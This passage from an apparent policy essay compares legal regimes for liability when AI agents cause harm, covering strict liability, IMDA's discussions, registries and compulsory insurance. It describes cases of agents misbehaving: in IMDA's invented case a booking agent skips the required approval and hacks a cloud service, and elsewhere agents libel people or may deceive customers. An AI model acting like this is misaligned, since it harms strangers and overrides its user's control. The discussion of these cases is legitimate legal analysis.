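Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024) suggest a better division of liability in *Insuring emerging risks from AI*. They expect it to fall mostly on developers and providers when a system is not capable enough for its task or pursues goals that conflict with its user's. They would also hold users liable for misuse, and for unreasonably dangerous uses of a system whose limits the users knew or should have known.

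A rule that names developers is harder to apply to open-source models. Once a developer has published its model, it can't switch off a stranger's copy or find out what goal the stranger gave it. Making the developer pay for whatever every copy did might lead it to stop publishing models, but exempting it would leave the victim of a hobbyist's agent with only the hobbyist to sue. MJ Rathbun's operator also switched between models from several providers, so under such a rule Shambaugh would have had to find out whose model wrote the attack on him.

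### Leaving several parties liable

Singapore's government has considered making a group of companies liable together. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) brought together more than 20 lawyers, academics and officials, including employees of OpenAI, Google and Meta, who took part in a personal capacity. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) summarises their discussions and makes no recommendation.

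The group tested the options on an invented case. Alice uses a personal assistant agent that Company Y built on another firm's model. She keeps her phone number and card details in a document with a cloud provider, and tells the agent to ask her before it does anything sensitive. She asks it to sign her up for a popular class that opens at midnight. The cloud service is down for maintenance, so the agent hacks into it. This prolongs the outage and exposes the documents of other customers, some of whom have their identities stolen. The agent's written reasoning shows that it would normally have asked first, but it decided that Alice was asleep and that the class might fill up.

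The victims might lose a negligence claim even if they knew all these facts. Company Y may not owe a duty to strangers, and a court might think hacking is too remote a consequence of using a booking assistant. Some of the group answered that unexpected behavior is foreseeable because everyone knows agents behave unexpectedly, but negligence law still requires a foreseeable *type* of harm. The group accepted that the hack might have happened even if everyone involved took reasonable care.

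Under strict liability, victims could claim against any of a defined set of parties, such as the model developer, Company Y and whoever deployed the agent. The defendants would then divide the cost according to how much control each had. Because dividing it could take years, the group also considered naming one party to pay first, chosen for its money or its closeness to the harm. Insurers have roughly this role under Britain's 2018 rule. The group also discussed capping the amount, covering only high-risk uses or sales to consumers, and limiting claims to victims one or two steps away from the agent.

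For negligence claims, the group suggested judging Alice by the standard of a "reasonable non-technical user", because constantly watching a general-purpose agent would be a heavy burden. This would protect someone who uses a company's product, but a court could reasonably expect more of a hobbyist who builds an agent from open-source parts. A small company might also be left with the cost if a stronger company used its contract terms to push it back on to them.

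Gervais and Nay (*The Phantom Agent*, 2026) also spread responsibility among developers, integrators, deployers and users, but they think existing law can do most of this. They argue that courts already treat intent as a practical tool, for instance when they attribute it to companies. A court could treat an agent's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, and a human or company would still be responsible for it. They propose five factors: how independently the agent acts, how persistently it pursues its goal, whether its design encourages people to rely on it, how hard its behaviour is to explain, and where it operates.

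Part of their evidence is an experiment in which agents faced repeated technical failures. In fifty trials, no agent drifted from its goal, and some tried new approaches, such as switching programming languages. This shows that agents can persist, but it gives little evidence of whether an agent meant to harm anybody. The subscription agent would score highly on persistence whether it won customers with lies or honest advertisements.

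The five factors also describe the agent, while the founder it libelled needs to know who will pay her. Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* that the factors are not a recognised legal test. On who should pay, Gervais and Nay say only that courts should distribute responsibility according to what each party controls. Their suggestion about evidence is more practical. Courts can already assume that evidence a party destroyed would have hurt that party's case, and Gervais and Nay would let them do the same when a defendant controlled a system but can't reconstruct what it did. This could be hard on a small company that never knew which logs to keep.

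Gervais and Nay's scheme does not always require fault. They think proving negligence will often be unrealistic, and mention compulsory insurance, compensation funds and strict liability for businesses as alternatives, without choosing between them.

### Registration and compulsory insurance

A legislature could require operators to register their agents without changing the rules on fault. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a registry that links each agent to at least one identified legal person, which can be a company. Software would check an agent's actions against legal instructions while the agent worked, and organisations would admit only registered agents.

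Naming a company gives the victim somebody with assets, while naming a human gives that person a personal reason to be careful but may also make them a scapegoat. The 2024 Act limits this danger. Regulations under it may require a company to nominate an individual, but that person must consent, as Sweden's registered editors must, and is responsible for the information the company gives the government, not for everything its cars do.

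Registration would help Shambaugh only if hobbyists took part. Someone who launches an open-source agent from a rented server can ignore a registry, but a platform such as GitHub could refuse access to unregistered agents, which is close to what Shambaugh proposed. Such a block would work less well against agents that use an ordinary browser as a person would. Small operators would also need software that works with the registry, and that software could cost more than registering.

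Insurance can pay for harm when the operator can't. Weil and colleagues favour compulsory insurance for some uses of AI and strict liability for some harms. Insurers could charge less to operators who meet safety standards, as car insurers do for careful drivers.

The earlier example of an agent that takes 100,000 actions a year shows how this might work. After the developer's improvements, the agent causes $100,000 of losses a year, or $50,000 if the operator also spends $30,000 on checking its actions. An operator with only $20,000 had almost no reason to buy the checks. If the law required insurance for the whole loss, the premium would be at least $100,000 without checks and $50,000 with them. At those minimum premiums, checking would save the operator $20,000. Insurance and checks together would still cost $80,000, and the operator would have to stop using the agent if its work was worth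 less than that.

At the same accident rate, a hobbyist whose agent took 1,000 unchecked actions a year would pay at least $1,000. Real rates may be far lower, but insurers must also cover their own costs, and they may refuse to insure an agent whose owner can rewrite it at will. Weil and colleagues warn that catastrophic harms could cost hundreds of billions of dollars, which may be more than insurers can cover, and suggest higher punitive damages to deter developers from taking such risks.

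A fund could pay victims when nobody can work out who caused the harm. For such cases, Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, propose strict or no-fault schemes for businesses and particular sectors. Small companies would then avoid expensive disputes over causation. But if all contributors paid the same amount, they would have little reason to supervise their agents, and they would also have to cover losses caused by the agents of hobbyists who paid nothing.

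### The case against a new statute

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce concluded that English law doesn't need a separate liability regime for AI. It expects contracts to divide most losses among the companies that build and use AI, and negligence law to cover many of the others (Freshfields, *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms*, 2026).

The taskforce also relied on judges to treat different causes of harm differently. A knife manufacturer is not normally liable for a stabbing, because the attacker made an independent decision, and AI companies will often escape liability for a criminal's misuse for the same reason. When an AI acts on its own, there may be no human wrongdoer to blame, so the taskforce was more willing to find AI companies liable. A statute that made one named person responsible for every harm would not make this distinction.

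The subscription company is a good example for the taskforce, since it could well have to pay all four of its victims under existing English law. Existing law also has no upfront cost for operators, who don't have to buy insurance or prove their financial standing before they try out an agent.

Strict liability for operators could discourage useful agents. Some members of IMDA's group feared that companies would stay out of markets where they faced unlimited claims, because harm from an agent can spread further and less predictably than harm from a defective product. An article in Solicitors Journal adds that deterring companies now could slow the improvements that would make agents safer. Blycha and colleagues do not reject strict liability, but think it would impede the use of agents unless operators had a practical way to manage and insure the risk.

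Naming the operator could also let the developer avoid liability. A victim with an easy claim against the operator has little reason to investigate the model, and a small operator may have signed away its right to recover the damages from the developer.

Some of these objections are weaker than they look. Part of IMDA's group worried that strict liability treats careful and careless companies identically, but a careful company causes fewer accidents and so pays less. A cap on liability would limit the open-ended risk. Under the 2018 rule, whoever pays the victim first need not bear the final cost, because the insurer can recover from others who are liable. For this to work with AI, the statute would have to stop developers from removing that right of recovery through their standard terms, and the developer would have to be liable on some ground.

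Existing law is least adequate for third parties. When an agent does something nobody could have foreseen, and everyone took reasonable care, the taskforce accepts that the victim bears the loss. Most of IMDA's group also thought existing law could handle many cases, but expected victims to have great difficulty proving their claims. Courts may not settle these questions soon, as Solicitors Journal found no decided case directly on the issue.

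A statute could address this problem without changing the rest of the law. It could require a business that runs an agent unattended, or the business's insurer, to compensate strangers the agent harms, up to a fixed sum and without proof of fault. Whoever paid could then recover the money from the developer. Hobbyists would stay under the ordinary rules because few could buy insurance, so the statute would not help Shambaugh. The legislature would also have to choose which losses to cover, since an agent with an email account and a blog is more likely to harm a stranger's finances or reputation than to injure anyone.
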